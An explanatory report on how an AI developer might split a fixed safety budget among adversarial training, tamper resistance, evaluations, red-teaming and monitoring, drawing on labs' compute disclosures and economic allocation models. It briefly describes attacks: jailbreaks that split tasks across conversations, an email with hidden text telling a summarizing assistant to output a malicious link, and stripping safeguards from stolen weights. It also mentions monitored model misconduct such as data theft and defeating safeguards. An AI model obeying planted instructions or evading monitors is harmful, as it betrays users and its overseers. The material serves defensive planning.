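# How an AI developer should divide a fixed safety budget among robustness measures

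## What a safety budget buys

An AI developer's safety budget is the computing power and staff time it sets aside to make its models safer. The budget is limited because the same chips and engineers could instead train the next model or serve paying customers. The developer divides it among five uses: training on adversarial data (examples of attacks), tamper resistance, evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring.

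Splitting the budget is difficult because the five measures don't produce comparable results. Engineers who train a model on attacks report the share of attacks that still get through. Engineers who build a monitor report how much harm it catches, how many harmless requests it blocks and how much computing it needs. An evaluation produces a score, and a red team produces a list of failures. A developer needs to know the residual risk, which is the harm it can still expect after paying for the safeguards, but there is no agreed way to calculate that from any of these results.

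Engineers measure compute, or computing work, in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps on a chip), hours of chip time, or money. A model's weights are the numbers that largely determine its output for a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines training as repeatedly adjusting those weights on the basis of examples. Inference is running the trained model to get an output. A developer pays for a training run once, but pays for inference every time anyone uses the model. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, involves both, because the model has to produce outputs before they can be rewarded.

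### Measures that change the model

Adversarial data are collected or generated examples of attacks that a developer uses to train a model or a classifier to resist them. Engineers find or construct inputs that make the model misbehave, then train it to handle those inputs properly, usually by refusing. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers need specific examples of a failure to train against it, so they keep having to catch up as attackers find new ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the method "a standard but flawed defense" and cites a competition that turned up over 60,000 exploits against 19 production systems. The training does make attacks harder, though, and the paper also reports that developers' robustness work has made safeguards take significantly more effort to get around.

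Tamper resistance is the degree to which safeguards survive when someone who holds the model's weights retrains or edits it. Work to increase it includes special training methods, "unlearning" (training that suppresses a dangerous ability) and filtering dangerous material out of the data before training starts. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defenses added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities. They also report that bad actors can still disable safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples. Tamper resistance matters most to a developer that publishes its weights, since nobody can recall them. If a developer keeps its weights private, this work protects against misuse in case they are stolen.

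### Monitoring

Monitoring is automatic or human checking of what a model does, in use or in training, with the power to flag or block it. It changes what happens when the model runs, not the model's weights. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a monitor for the company's own research. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

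Developers have other options besides the five uses. OpenAI lists monitoring, alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and security measures as three separate safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, instead groups safeguards by stage, starting in the research stage with sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach. Alignment training and sandboxes both lower risk and use compute, and they address risks that the five measures cover only lightly.

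### Measures that change what the developer knows

An evaluation is a repeatable measurement of a known ability, tendency or safeguard. Red-teaming is a search, by people or models, for unknown failures. The 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defined red-teaming more loosely as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which would also cover most evaluations. The narrower definition is more useful for budgeting because searching and measuring cost different amounts and provide different information.

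Neither activity makes a model safer unless someone acts on the result. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft's AI red team only identifies risks, while product teams have the resources to fix them. In one case, the red team found that a video-processing service relied on an outdated component, which let an attacker use a doctored video file to reach internal systems. The service's engineers removed the danger by updating the component and isolating it from the network. If the budget had covered only the red team's work, the flaw would have been documented but not fixed.

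Evaluations can work the same way. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests lowered the risk by changing how the companies released the models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes the concern that some red-teaming is more performance than risk reduction. It is hard for outsiders to tell which kind of testing a company has done, since it can publish the same account whether or not anyone acted on the results.

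### Four threat routes

Harm can come about in four ways that matter for dividing the budget. The first is a user's attack, or jailbreaking, in which someone writes prompts designed to get past the safeguards. One technique is to break a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces and ask for them in separate conversations.

Planted instructions reach the model through content it reads for an honest user. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarizes email. A scammer sends an email with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its instructions and output a malicious link, and the victim is the user who asked for the summary.

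An attacker who obtains a model's weights can retrain or edit them until the safeguards are gone. A model can also misbehave without any attacker. OpenAI monitors for behaviors including unauthorized access, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to defeat safeguards.

| Measure | User's attack | Planted instructions | Altered weights | Model's own misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial data | Lowers risk | Lowers risk | Little effect | Little effect |
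| Tamper resistance | No effect | No effect | Lowers risk | No effect |
| Monitoring | Lowers risk | Lowers risk | No effect once the weights are on someone else's machine | Lowers risk |
| Evaluations | Inform | Inform | Inform | Inform |
| Red-teaming | Informs | Informs | Informs | Informs |

In the column for altered weights, tamper resistance is the only measure left, because anyone who holds the weights can train away the refusals learned from adversarial data and run the model without the developer's monitor. Tamper resistance does nothing for the other three routes, so a developer that ranked its measures by how many jailbreaks they stop would give it none of the budget, however likely it was that someone would get hold of the weights. In an intermediate case, some companies let customers retrain a model through an online service without handing over the weights, and the developer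 can still monitor both the retraining and the use.

The five measures also offer little protection against the model's own misconduct. Training on attacks teaches a model to resist other people, so it helps little when the model misbehaves without anyone prompting it. Only monitoring acts on such misconduct directly, so much of the protection has to come from alignment training and sandboxes.

### Three kinds of cost

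A developer pays for training on adversarial data and training for tamper resistance once per model, however many people use it. Evaluations and red-teaming recur with each version, because a result for the old version may not hold for the new one. The cost of monitoring grows with use. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored. The monitor also covers the company's own reinforcement learning runs in which the model has tools, so a bigger training run costs more to monitor.

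In symbols, the compute a developer spends on the five measures for one model is

total = T + nV + hU

where T is the one-off training cost, n the number of versions, V the cost of testing one version, h the monitoring overhead and U the inference compute being monitored. Take an invented developer with T = 40, n = 4, V = 5, h = 0.2 and U = 200, in any unit of compute. It spends 40 on training, 20 on testing and 40 on monitoring, 100 in all. If customers then use the model twice as much, monitoring alone costs 80 and the total is 140. With the budget fixed at 100, the developer has to watch less of the traffic, find a cheaper monitor or take the 40 from the other measures. A split that was right at launch can be unaffordable a year later without anyone having changed their mind about the risks.

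These categories are approximate. Developers often have to train against new attacks after release, so T is not always a one-time cost. But a collection of attacks can be reused for the next model.

A developer has two safety budgets to divide, computing power and staff time, and either can run out first. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that red-teaming takes much more human effort than running benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Software can generate and score attacks in bulk, but they still needed specialists to judge answers about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, and extra chips can't replace those specialists.

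### Two hard cases

Anthropic guards some of its models with classifiers, separate programs that check whether a conversation should be blocked. Training them on synthetic examples resembles work on adversarial data, but a classifier in operation counts as monitoring, because it changes what happens when the guarded model runs and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It therefore covers the same threat routes as other monitoring, and it doesn't protect against someone who has the weights and can run the model without it.

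The costs need splitting, though. Generating the examples and training the classifier is a one-off expense that belongs under adversarial data, while running the classifier is a recurring one, and either can change without the other. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that running the first version added 23.7% to the model's inference cost. Anthropic later used the same method of generating training data to build classifiers that reuse the guarded model's internal calculations. The best of them added only one layer's worth of compute (a model has many layers) and slightly outperformed a standalone classifier whose overhead was about 25%. That result had not yet been tested against attackers who adapt to the defense. If it holds, a modest one-off outlay on design would remove most of a cost that otherwise grows with every user.

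The other hard case is a red-team finding that becomes a test. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) observes that red-teaming is often episodic, in that a team finds a weakness once and nobody applies the same pressure to the next version. It proposes turning findings into tests that run repeatedly. Once a team does that, the attack is known, and rerunning it is evaluation, which costs less per run than red-teaming. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes Anthropic taking a similar view, describing red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can precede automated, quantitative methods. Automated attack tools count as red-teaming if they invent new attacks and as evaluation if they only rerun a fixed library of old ones, whatever the vendor calls them.

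A developer can also train on the finding, which makes it adversarial data, so one discovery may fall under three headings. But if engineers train a model on an attack and then test it with the same attack, a good score may show only that the model has learned that example. They have to keep some attacks out of the training data to test whether the model resists attacks it hasn't seen.

### Results in different units

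Even for a single measure, different units can give different results. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people attack several versions of Anthropic's classifiers. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An older system had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. A newer "exchange" classifier, which reads each answer together with the question, had 2 in 226,000. A cheaper two-stage system, where a small classifier passes suspicious cases to a larger one, had 5 in 569,000.

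The two newer systems had nearly the same number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries, 0.00885 and 0.00878, though these rates are imprecise because they rest on only two and five vulnerabilities. Attackers took longer on average to find a vulnerability in the exchange classifier than in the two-stage system, where the mean was 33 hours. Paid red-teamers found one attack on the exchange classifier that worked on all eight questions and none on the two-stage system, although experts outside the bounty program did find some using automated tools. The two-stage system also used less than a fifth as much compute. A developer choosing between the two would have to decide which of these measures tracks real harm, and the experiment can't settle that.

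Comparisons between measures are harder still. Bengio and colleagues report the proportion of planted-instruction attacks that succeed within ten attempts. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, they instead cite a finding that maliciously retrained versions did not reach high capability thresholds. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, values a test by the largest factor by which one result can shift belief about a model's safety. To estimate expected harm from any of these, a developer also needs to know how many people will attempt an attack, how much effort they will put in and how much damage one success would do.

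## What laboratories disclose about safety compute and staff

Outsiders who want to judge how a developer divides its safety budget have only a handful of published figures, most of them about compute. These figures use different denominators, so the same company can look generous on one and stingy on another.

### Anthropic's 6%

The most direct figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which covers how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own), and how compute is allocated. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

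Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, the estimate excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities. It also excludes the compute used to run safety classifiers, which Anthropic counts separately. Both exclusions lower the figure, which Anthropic calls conservative.

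The 6% is a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. The economist Li Gan calculated from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that paying customers received at most 27–38% of its compute spending (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). If research and development took two thirds of all Anthropic's compute, the 6% would be 4% of the total. The sample is also short, at eight days. A large training run in that period would have lowered the share, and a gap between runs would have raised it.

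Anthropic gave a second figure, 12%, and press reports disagree about what it measures. IT之家 reports that safety research takes about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research, which would be twice its 6% share of Anthropic's research compute overall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports instead that AI-driven research made up about 12% of all Anthropic's research compute, which would mean the figure does not measure safety work. Both reports give the same account of the 6% figure, so it is the safer one to quote.

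Even a perfectly measured share of compute would be a poor guide to safety effort. Anthropic says that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so a team could double its safety staff and barely change the 6% figure. The company's oversight figures show that human attention is scarce by comparison. Its after-the-fact monitoring flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further checks, and roughly 50 of the most urgent, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, go to a person.

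### Why a better classifier can shrink the reported share

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, propose a standard form for compute disclosures. Their example is an imaginary company that uses 19% of its compute to serve customers, 4% for safeguard classifiers, 64% for capabilities research and 4% for research with minimal benefit to capabilities, such as safety research. Another 7% is idle. Research with minimal benefit to capabilities therefore gets 5.9% of the company's research compute (4 of 68 points), very close to Anthropic's estimate.

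In this example, the classifiers use as much compute as the safety research. Anthropic's rules would exclude the classifiers, so they would omit half of the compute used for safety.

Counting classifiers as safety spending can make an efficiency gain look like a cut. Suppose engineers build a classifier that stops the same attacks with a fifth of the compute, which is about the reduction that Anthropic's two-stage system achieved over its "exchange" classifier. The classifiers' share falls from 4% to 0.8%, and the company's total for safety falls from 8% to 4.8%. Its customers are as well protected as before, but its disclosures show a 40% drop in safety spending.

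Leaving classifiers out doesn't fully solve this. If the company gives the 3.2 points it saved to capabilities research, that category grows to 67.2%, and safety's share of research compute falls from 5.9% to 5.6%. If classifiers are counted, a company could raise its reported share by running a wasteful one. The share of compute spent on monitoring therefore means little unless the company also publishes what the monitor catches.

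### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI promised a much larger share in July 2023, when it set up a team for "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Gan recounts that the company pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the problem over four years.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported later that month, citing unnamed people, that the team never got close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

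The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and AI companies have bought a great deal more since. If a company's compute doubles every year, a fifth of its original stock is only 2.5% of the total after three years. The wording didn't make clear whether the team would have a fifth of those chips throughout or a fixed amount of computing spread over the period. OpenAI published no schedule that would have let outsiders check.

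To be useful, a commitment on safety compute or staff would need to be set as a share of a total that grows with the company, reported often enough to catch a shortfall, and checked against the company's records by someone outside it.

### Agent labor and moving chips

OpenAI's 2026 disclosures describe its research organization as a whole. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 6 September 2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that before June, agents in the research organization ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day.

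By then the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, which is comparable to a salary, although OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower.

This matters for dividing a safety budget because a red team short of people can now buy some of its labor as inference compute, which a headcount won't include. It is uncertain how much staff time that compute replaces, since an agent-workday measures running time, not useful output. More than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects research progress to lag behind these usage figures. It argues that an automated researcher can also be an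 automated safety researcher, but the published ratio doesn't separate safety work from other work.

OpenAI also disclosed how its chip allocation changed when it restricted a model. On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, which OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra, might have hacking abilities that the company's risk policy classes as critical, so OpenAI had to move the model into higher-security environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

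Those three percentages are enough to work out the rest. If Astra-class models started with A chips and the others with B, then

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so B is about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models had held roughly a quarter of the chips in the analysis, and total use fell by only about 2%.

The Next Web concludes that compute moves to other uses when a model is restricted, and OpenAI similarly says that compute stays valuable under new controls and gets used elsewhere. Restricting a dangerous model therefore doesn't automatically give safety work more compute. A company that wants the freed chips to go to evaluations or monitoring has to reserve them before other teams take them. The data don't show how much compute went to safety in this case, because OpenAI sorted the chips by model and not by purpose. They do show that allocations can change drastically in a week, which is another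 reason to be careful with Anthropic's snapshot.

### Counting papers and people

When companies don't disclose their spending, outsiders can count their research publications instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, from January 2026, estimated the proportion of laboratories' research output that concerned safety. The most surprising result was what the author calls a "very robust downwards trend" for Anthropic. The author concludes that the company's reputation for safety rests mostly on its work from around 2023.

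According to the same post, the share of safety work inside Anthropic may not have changed. The teams that build products such as Claude Code, its programming agent, may simply have become more vocal and more interesting to the public. For example, if a company publishes 20 safety papers a year and its other publications rise from 20 to 60, safety falls from half of its output to a quarter without any cut to its safety teams.

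A worse problem for dividing a budget is that publication counts will tend to overstate research on new defenses and understate monitoring and red-teaming, even if someone classifies every paper correctly. A new training method is easy to write up as a paper, but a year spent keeping a monitor running usually isn't. Companies also have good reasons not to disclose attacks they haven't fixed.

Headcounts would capture some of that missing work, particularly red-teaming, where specialists' time is the main constraint. But mixed-purpose work complicates headcounts, as it does Anthropic's compute figure. An engineer who makes a model follow instructions more reliably may be improving both the product and its resistance to planted instructions. A company could start counting that engineer as safety staff without hiring anyone or changing what anyone does. For a headcount to be useful, the company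 would have to state whom it includes and how much of each person's time it counts.

### Proposals for a larger budget

Several people have proposed setting the size of the safety budget from outside the lab. Gan cites a 2024 paper in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Dean and Larsen propose capping compute for capabilities research instead. They want to slow AI development, and the displaced compute could go to safety research, among other uses.

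Under the scheme, a company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long. It uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work, and converts usage of different chips into a common unit. It then publishes the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects. Finally, an outside auditor checks the breakdown.

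The blog version of the proposal, by Larsen and Dean, includes an example of how the breakdown might change.

| Use of compute | Before | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| Non-capabilities work as a share of all research compute | 6% | 37% |

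The last row, calculated from the others, rises from 6% to 37%. That is enough to satisfy the call for a third if compute is treated as the budget, although non-capabilities research grows less than threefold. Most of the rise comes from a reduction in capabilities research. A company can therefore meet a minimum share of research compute by doing more safety work or by doing less other research, and these have very different effects on how much protection it gets.

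Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to put something more durable in place.

All of this depends on what counts as capabilities work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that reasonable experts can apply consistently, that holds up when companies relabel their work, and that slows AI progress when regulators restrict the work it covers. They note that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three requirements, but they reject that option, partly because it would leave companies no compute exempt from the restrictions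 for improving safety.

In their compromise, they accept some over-counting. They would rather label harmless work as capabilities research than miss a useful capabilities project, and they are not much concerned with how the definition treats work that uses little compute. That makes sense for slowing AI down, but any safety project that also improves the model would have to compete with ordinary capabilities research for the capped compute. Developers would then have a reason to spend their safety budget on work with no commercial benefit, whether or not it reduces the most risk.

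Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that audited disclosures should come before almost any other restriction on AI research, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on unmonitored chips. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic auditing method is not robust enough when companies have strong reasons to cheat, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the possible error is larger than the 4% their first example gives to non-capabilities research. Auditors could then confirm a large cut in capabilities research but could not tell whether a company had doubled its safety research or ended it.

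### Whether customers or research should pay

Gan examines where extra safety compute should come from. In the model, one company initially gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. AI then advances from automating programming to outperforming top experts. At full speed, this advance takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of a catastrophe in which humans permanently lose control of AI. The 18-month and 75% figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents the results as consequences of that project's judgments, not as estimates of the real risk.

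The danger at any moment is

hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

where h is the risk per month of having a model at its current level of ability, k is the risk of each step up in ability, pace is the speed of those steps, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Knowledge gained early is valuable because it reduces all the hazard that comes later. Slowing research gives knowledge more time to build up before each new level, but it also means spending more months exposed at the current one.

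Safety compute has diminishing returns in the model. If s is safety's share of compute, knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to

½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

At the starting safety share of 5%, half of the learning comes from studying models the company has already deployed, which needs no dedicated compute. Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

A regulator then limits how much service customers can lose. In the main case the limit is 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months. That value grows with the square root of customers' compute, so their share, if held constant over the period, can be cut from 45% to 45% × 0.885², or 35.2%. If capabilities research keeps its 50%, safety gets 14.8%, nearly three times its previous share. By the formula above, learning speeds up by 36%.

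The company could instead take the compute from capabilities research. Customers would keep their share for now, but better models would arrive later. The race would also end later, delaying the point when chips used to train new models might become available to customers. At the 14.8% allocation, each percentage point taken from research delays the end of the race by about 0.11 months. It also reduces the hazard 25% more than a point taken from customers, because safety knowledge has longer to accumulate.

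Whether it is better to take compute from customers or from research depends on what happens to the research chips at the end. If customers can use all of them at once, delay deprives customers of a lot of service. Taking compute from customers then removes 0.084 units of hazard per unit of lost service, against 0.062 for taking it from research. If customers can't use any of the freed chips, the figure for research rises to 0.111 and research becomes the better source. The two sources are equally good when customers end up with 63.5% of the compute after the finish.

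Gan also finds that safety work funded by customers should come early, when it protects against the most future hazard and when customers' compute is worth less because the models are weaker. With the 11.5% limit, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from a more optimistic 25% to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also allowed cuts to capabilities research.

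The answer changes for a company that spends much more on research than the model assumes. Above a research share of about 64%, taking compute from capabilities research loses less value than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every freed chip. Gan puts at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending outside paying customers, and concludes from those accounts that the compute should come from research. The figure suggests that Anthropic is above the threshold, but compute outside paying customers can also include safety research and free use. Allowing a larger loss of service also favors taking compute from research, because each further cut hurts customers more when they have less compute left.

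Several of the model's assumptions are open to dispute. It assumes that the danger ends once AI reaches the top level, and it represents rivals only as a 12-month limit on delay. It also treats safety as a single pool of research that produces knowledge, so it doesn't separately represent a monitor whose cost rises and falls with customer traffic. Taking compute from customers would reduce the traffic to monitor, which makes that source of compute slightly cheaper than Gan's figures imply. The model helps a developer decide how large the pool should be and when to spend it, but not what to buy with it.

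### The missing split

None of these disclosures breaks down safety spending by the five measures. OpenAI's 20% figure for monitoring overhead comes closest, but it covers only one of them. Anthropic's 6% combines many kinds of safety research and leaves out the classifiers.

Dean and Larsen's form wouldn't fill the gap as it stands. It gives classifiers their own line but groups evaluations under internal inference, along with coding agents and the outputs that models produce during reinforcement learning. Training on attacks could count as safety or capabilities research, depending on whether it also makes the model more capable. The form also lists data filtering among the central examples of capabilities work. A developer that removed weapons-related material from its training data to make its model tamper-resistant might therefore have to report that work under capabilities, the category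 the scheme is meant to shrink.

The missing compute data would be fairly easy to collect. The proposed logs already record each job's type and link each monitoring job to the work it monitors, so an auditor could calculate monitoring overhead directly. One more field, naming the safety measure each job serves, would show most of how compute is divided among measures. Staff time would need its own record, because a biologist who spends a month questioning a model about pathogens uses hardly any chip-hours.

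## The rule for splitting a fixed budget

According to economic theory, at the best split of a fixed safety budget, the last unit spent on each measure lowers residual risk by the same amount. Even a complete breakdown of a developer's safety spending wouldn't show whether its split meets this test.

Suppose the last unit of spending on red-teaming lowers expected harm by 3 and the last unit on monitoring lowers it by 1. The developer can lower expected harm by roughly 2 more by moving a unit from monitoring to red-teaming. Returns usually diminish as spending grows, because engineers tend to do the most useful work first, so each transfer narrows the gap. The developer should keep moving money until the last unit spent on each measure lowers expected harm by the same amount.

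The US government adopted the same test in *The National Strategy for Homeland Security*, aiming to distribute extra funding so that "the value added is approximately equal in each sector". Farrow (2007), in *The Economics of Homeland Security Expenditures*, supplied six models that derive a rule of this kind, noting that most economists would expect such a rule but that the literature contained few models deriving it.

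### The condition with two resources

Let x_i be the amount of work a developer does on measure i, and R(x) the residual risk that results from all these choices together. Each unit of work on measure i needs c_i of compute and s_i of staff time. The developer's problem is to

minimize R(x), subject to Σ c_i·x_i ≤ C and Σ s_i·x_i ≤ S

where C and S are the compute and staff time available, Σ means the sum over all measures, and no x_i can be negative.

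The standard method puts a price on each resource, λ for compute and μ for staff, and adds the priced overspending to the risk:

R(x) + λ·(Σ c_i·x_i − C) + μ·(Σ s_i·x_i − S)

At the minimum, a tiny change in any funded measure leaves this total unchanged. Its derivative with respect to x_i is therefore zero, which gives

−∂R/∂x_i = λ·c_i + μ·s_i

The left side is the measure's marginal return, and the right side is the cost of a unit of the work at the two prices. If returns diminish everywhere, a split that meets this condition and stays within both limits is the best one.

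λ is how much residual risk would fall if the developer had one more unit of compute and used it well, and μ is the same for staff time. Economists call such a number a shadow price, and Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021) interpret the multiplier in their model this way in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*. If the best split leaves some compute unused, λ is zero, because more compute wouldn't reduce the risk further.

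If a measure acts on several threat routes, as monitoring does, its marginal return is the sum of its effects on each route.

### Three routes and a budget of 100

In an invented example, a developer has 100 units of a single resource to divide among three threat routes, each with its own measure. Each unit spent on a route cuts the remaining expected loss there by a constant percentage, about 5% on the first, 10% on the second and 2% on the third.

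| Route | Loss after spending x | Best split | Loss left | Equal split | Loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100·exp(−0.05x) | 65.8 | 3.7 | 33.3 | 18.9 |
| Second | 40·exp(−0.10x) | 30.7 | 1.9 | 33.3 | 1.4 |
| Third | 10·exp(−0.02x) | 3.5 | 9.3 | 33.3 | 5.1 |
| Total | | 100 | 14.9 | 100 | 25.4 |

To find the best split, differentiate each loss and set the three marginal returns equal to λ:

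5·exp(−0.05x₁) = 4·exp(−0.10x₂) = 0.2·exp(−0.02x₃) = λ

Spending on the three routes is then 20·ln(5/λ), 10·ln(4/λ) and 50·ln(0.2/λ). These amounts add up to 100 when λ is about 0.186. The first unit of the budget removes almost 5 units of loss, and a 101st unit would remove less than 0.2.

At the best split, another unit of budget would remove about 2% of the 9.3 in risk remaining on the third route, 5% of the 3.7 on the first, or 10% of the 1.9 on the second. These reductions are roughly equal, so the third route has no priority for the next unit, even though it accounts for most of the total remaining risk of 14.9. A manager who always funded the route with the largest remaining risk would end up with about 6.1 on every route and a total of 18.2, more than a fifth higher than at the best split.

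The developer doesn't need to hit the best split exactly. Moving five units from the first route to the third raises the total loss by less than 0.2, because the two routes have nearly equal returns close to the best split. The equal split raises the loss far more because it takes 32 units from the first route. A developer with rough estimates can avoid mistakes of that size if the estimates are right about which measures are still productive.

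### When staff run out before compute

Now suppose every unit of work needs one unit of compute, and the second route depends on specialists. Each unit of work on that route takes one unit of staff time, and each unit on the other two routes takes 0.2. The developer still has 100 units of compute.

| Staff time available | First route | Second route | Third route | Compute left over | Loss left | λ | μ |
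|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65.8 | 30.7 | 3.5 | 0 | 14.9 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 40 | 67.4 | 25.0 | 7.6 | 0 | 15.3 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 67.1 | 15.2 | 6.8 | 10.9 | 21.0 | 0 | 0.87 |

With 50 units of staff time, staffing isn't a constraint and the earlier answer still holds. With 40, both staff time and compute are scarce, and the developer should shift work away from the second route, even though it gains the most from each unit of compute. A unit of staff time is then worth about 1.5 units of compute. If AI agents could do a unit of the specialists' work with less compute than that, the developer should use them.

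With 30, the developer leaves almost 11 units of compute idle, and its residual risk is 40% higher than in the first case. More chips wouldn't help, because nobody has time to use them. The remedy is to hire more people or find work that needs fewer people. An outsider who saw only the compute figures might conclude that the developer was holding back on safety and press it to buy more chips.

### Where the rule breaks

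The equality applies only to measures that get some of the budget. A measure should get nothing if even its first unit would reduce loss by less than the value of the resources it uses, measured at λ and μ. In the one-resource example, a developer with 90 units instead of 100 should spend nothing on the third route. That route then accounts for 10 of the 16.9 units of remaining loss, but the first unit spent on it would remove only 0.20, while the next unit spent on either of the other two would remove 0.23. The developer should start spending on the third route once the budget exceeds 94.3 units.

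A measure that has no effect below a minimum spend is a bigger problem. Suppose the measure on the second route needs 20 units of set-up work before it has any effect, and then performs as before. The first unit spent there achieves nothing, so a developer that compares marginal returns spends nothing on that route. It spends 74.6 on the first route and 25.4 on the third. This split satisfies the condition but leaves a loss of 48.4. If the developer instead spends 54.8 on the first route and 45.2 on the second, including the set-up, the loss is only 19.7.

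Minimum spends also make the best split change abruptly as the budget grows, so the right split for one budget can be a poor guide to dividing a slightly larger one. With a budget of 50, this developer should put everything into the first route. With 55, it should put 24.8 into the first and 30.2 into the second. To find the best split, the developer has to work out the best result for each combination of funded measures and compare the totals. Five measures have only 32 combinations, so this is easy if the developer knows the curves.

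Some projects can't be partly funded. A developer with 10 units to spend might have one such project that costs 6 and cuts expected harm by 12, and two others that each cost 5 and cut it by 9. The first has the best return per unit, but funding it leaves only 4 units, which is too little for either of the others. The two smaller projects together use the whole budget and cut harm by 18.

*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) treats the choice among security products as this type of problem, known as a knapsack problem. Each product multiplies the chance of a breach by some factor, so two independent products that each stop half of all attacks let a quarter through. The buyer looks for the affordable set that makes a breach least likely. The paper then simplifies the problem by letting the buyer purchase fractions of a product. This approximation is reasonable when each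 project is small compared with the budget, but a single large training run may take up too much of a safety budget for the approximation to work.

### How large the budget should be

The best-known economic model of security spending concerns the size of the budget. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a firm that protects one set of information, such as a list of customers. If the firm spends nothing extra, an attack succeeds with probability v. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers the probability of success to S(z, v), and the firm chooses z to maximize

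[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

This is the loss prevented minus the cost. The firm should keep spending until one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

A developer with a fixed budget may have to stop sooner. If its last dollar still prevents three dollars of loss, λ is 3 and the budget is too small by this standard. The developer can still use the equal-return rule to divide the budget it has.

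Gordon and Loeb found that the best z never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. The exponential curves in the three-route example illustrate why. If the loss after spending x is A·exp(−kx), the sum of loss and spending is smallest at x = ln(kA)/k. Dividing this by A gives ln(kA)/(kA), which is never larger than 1/e.

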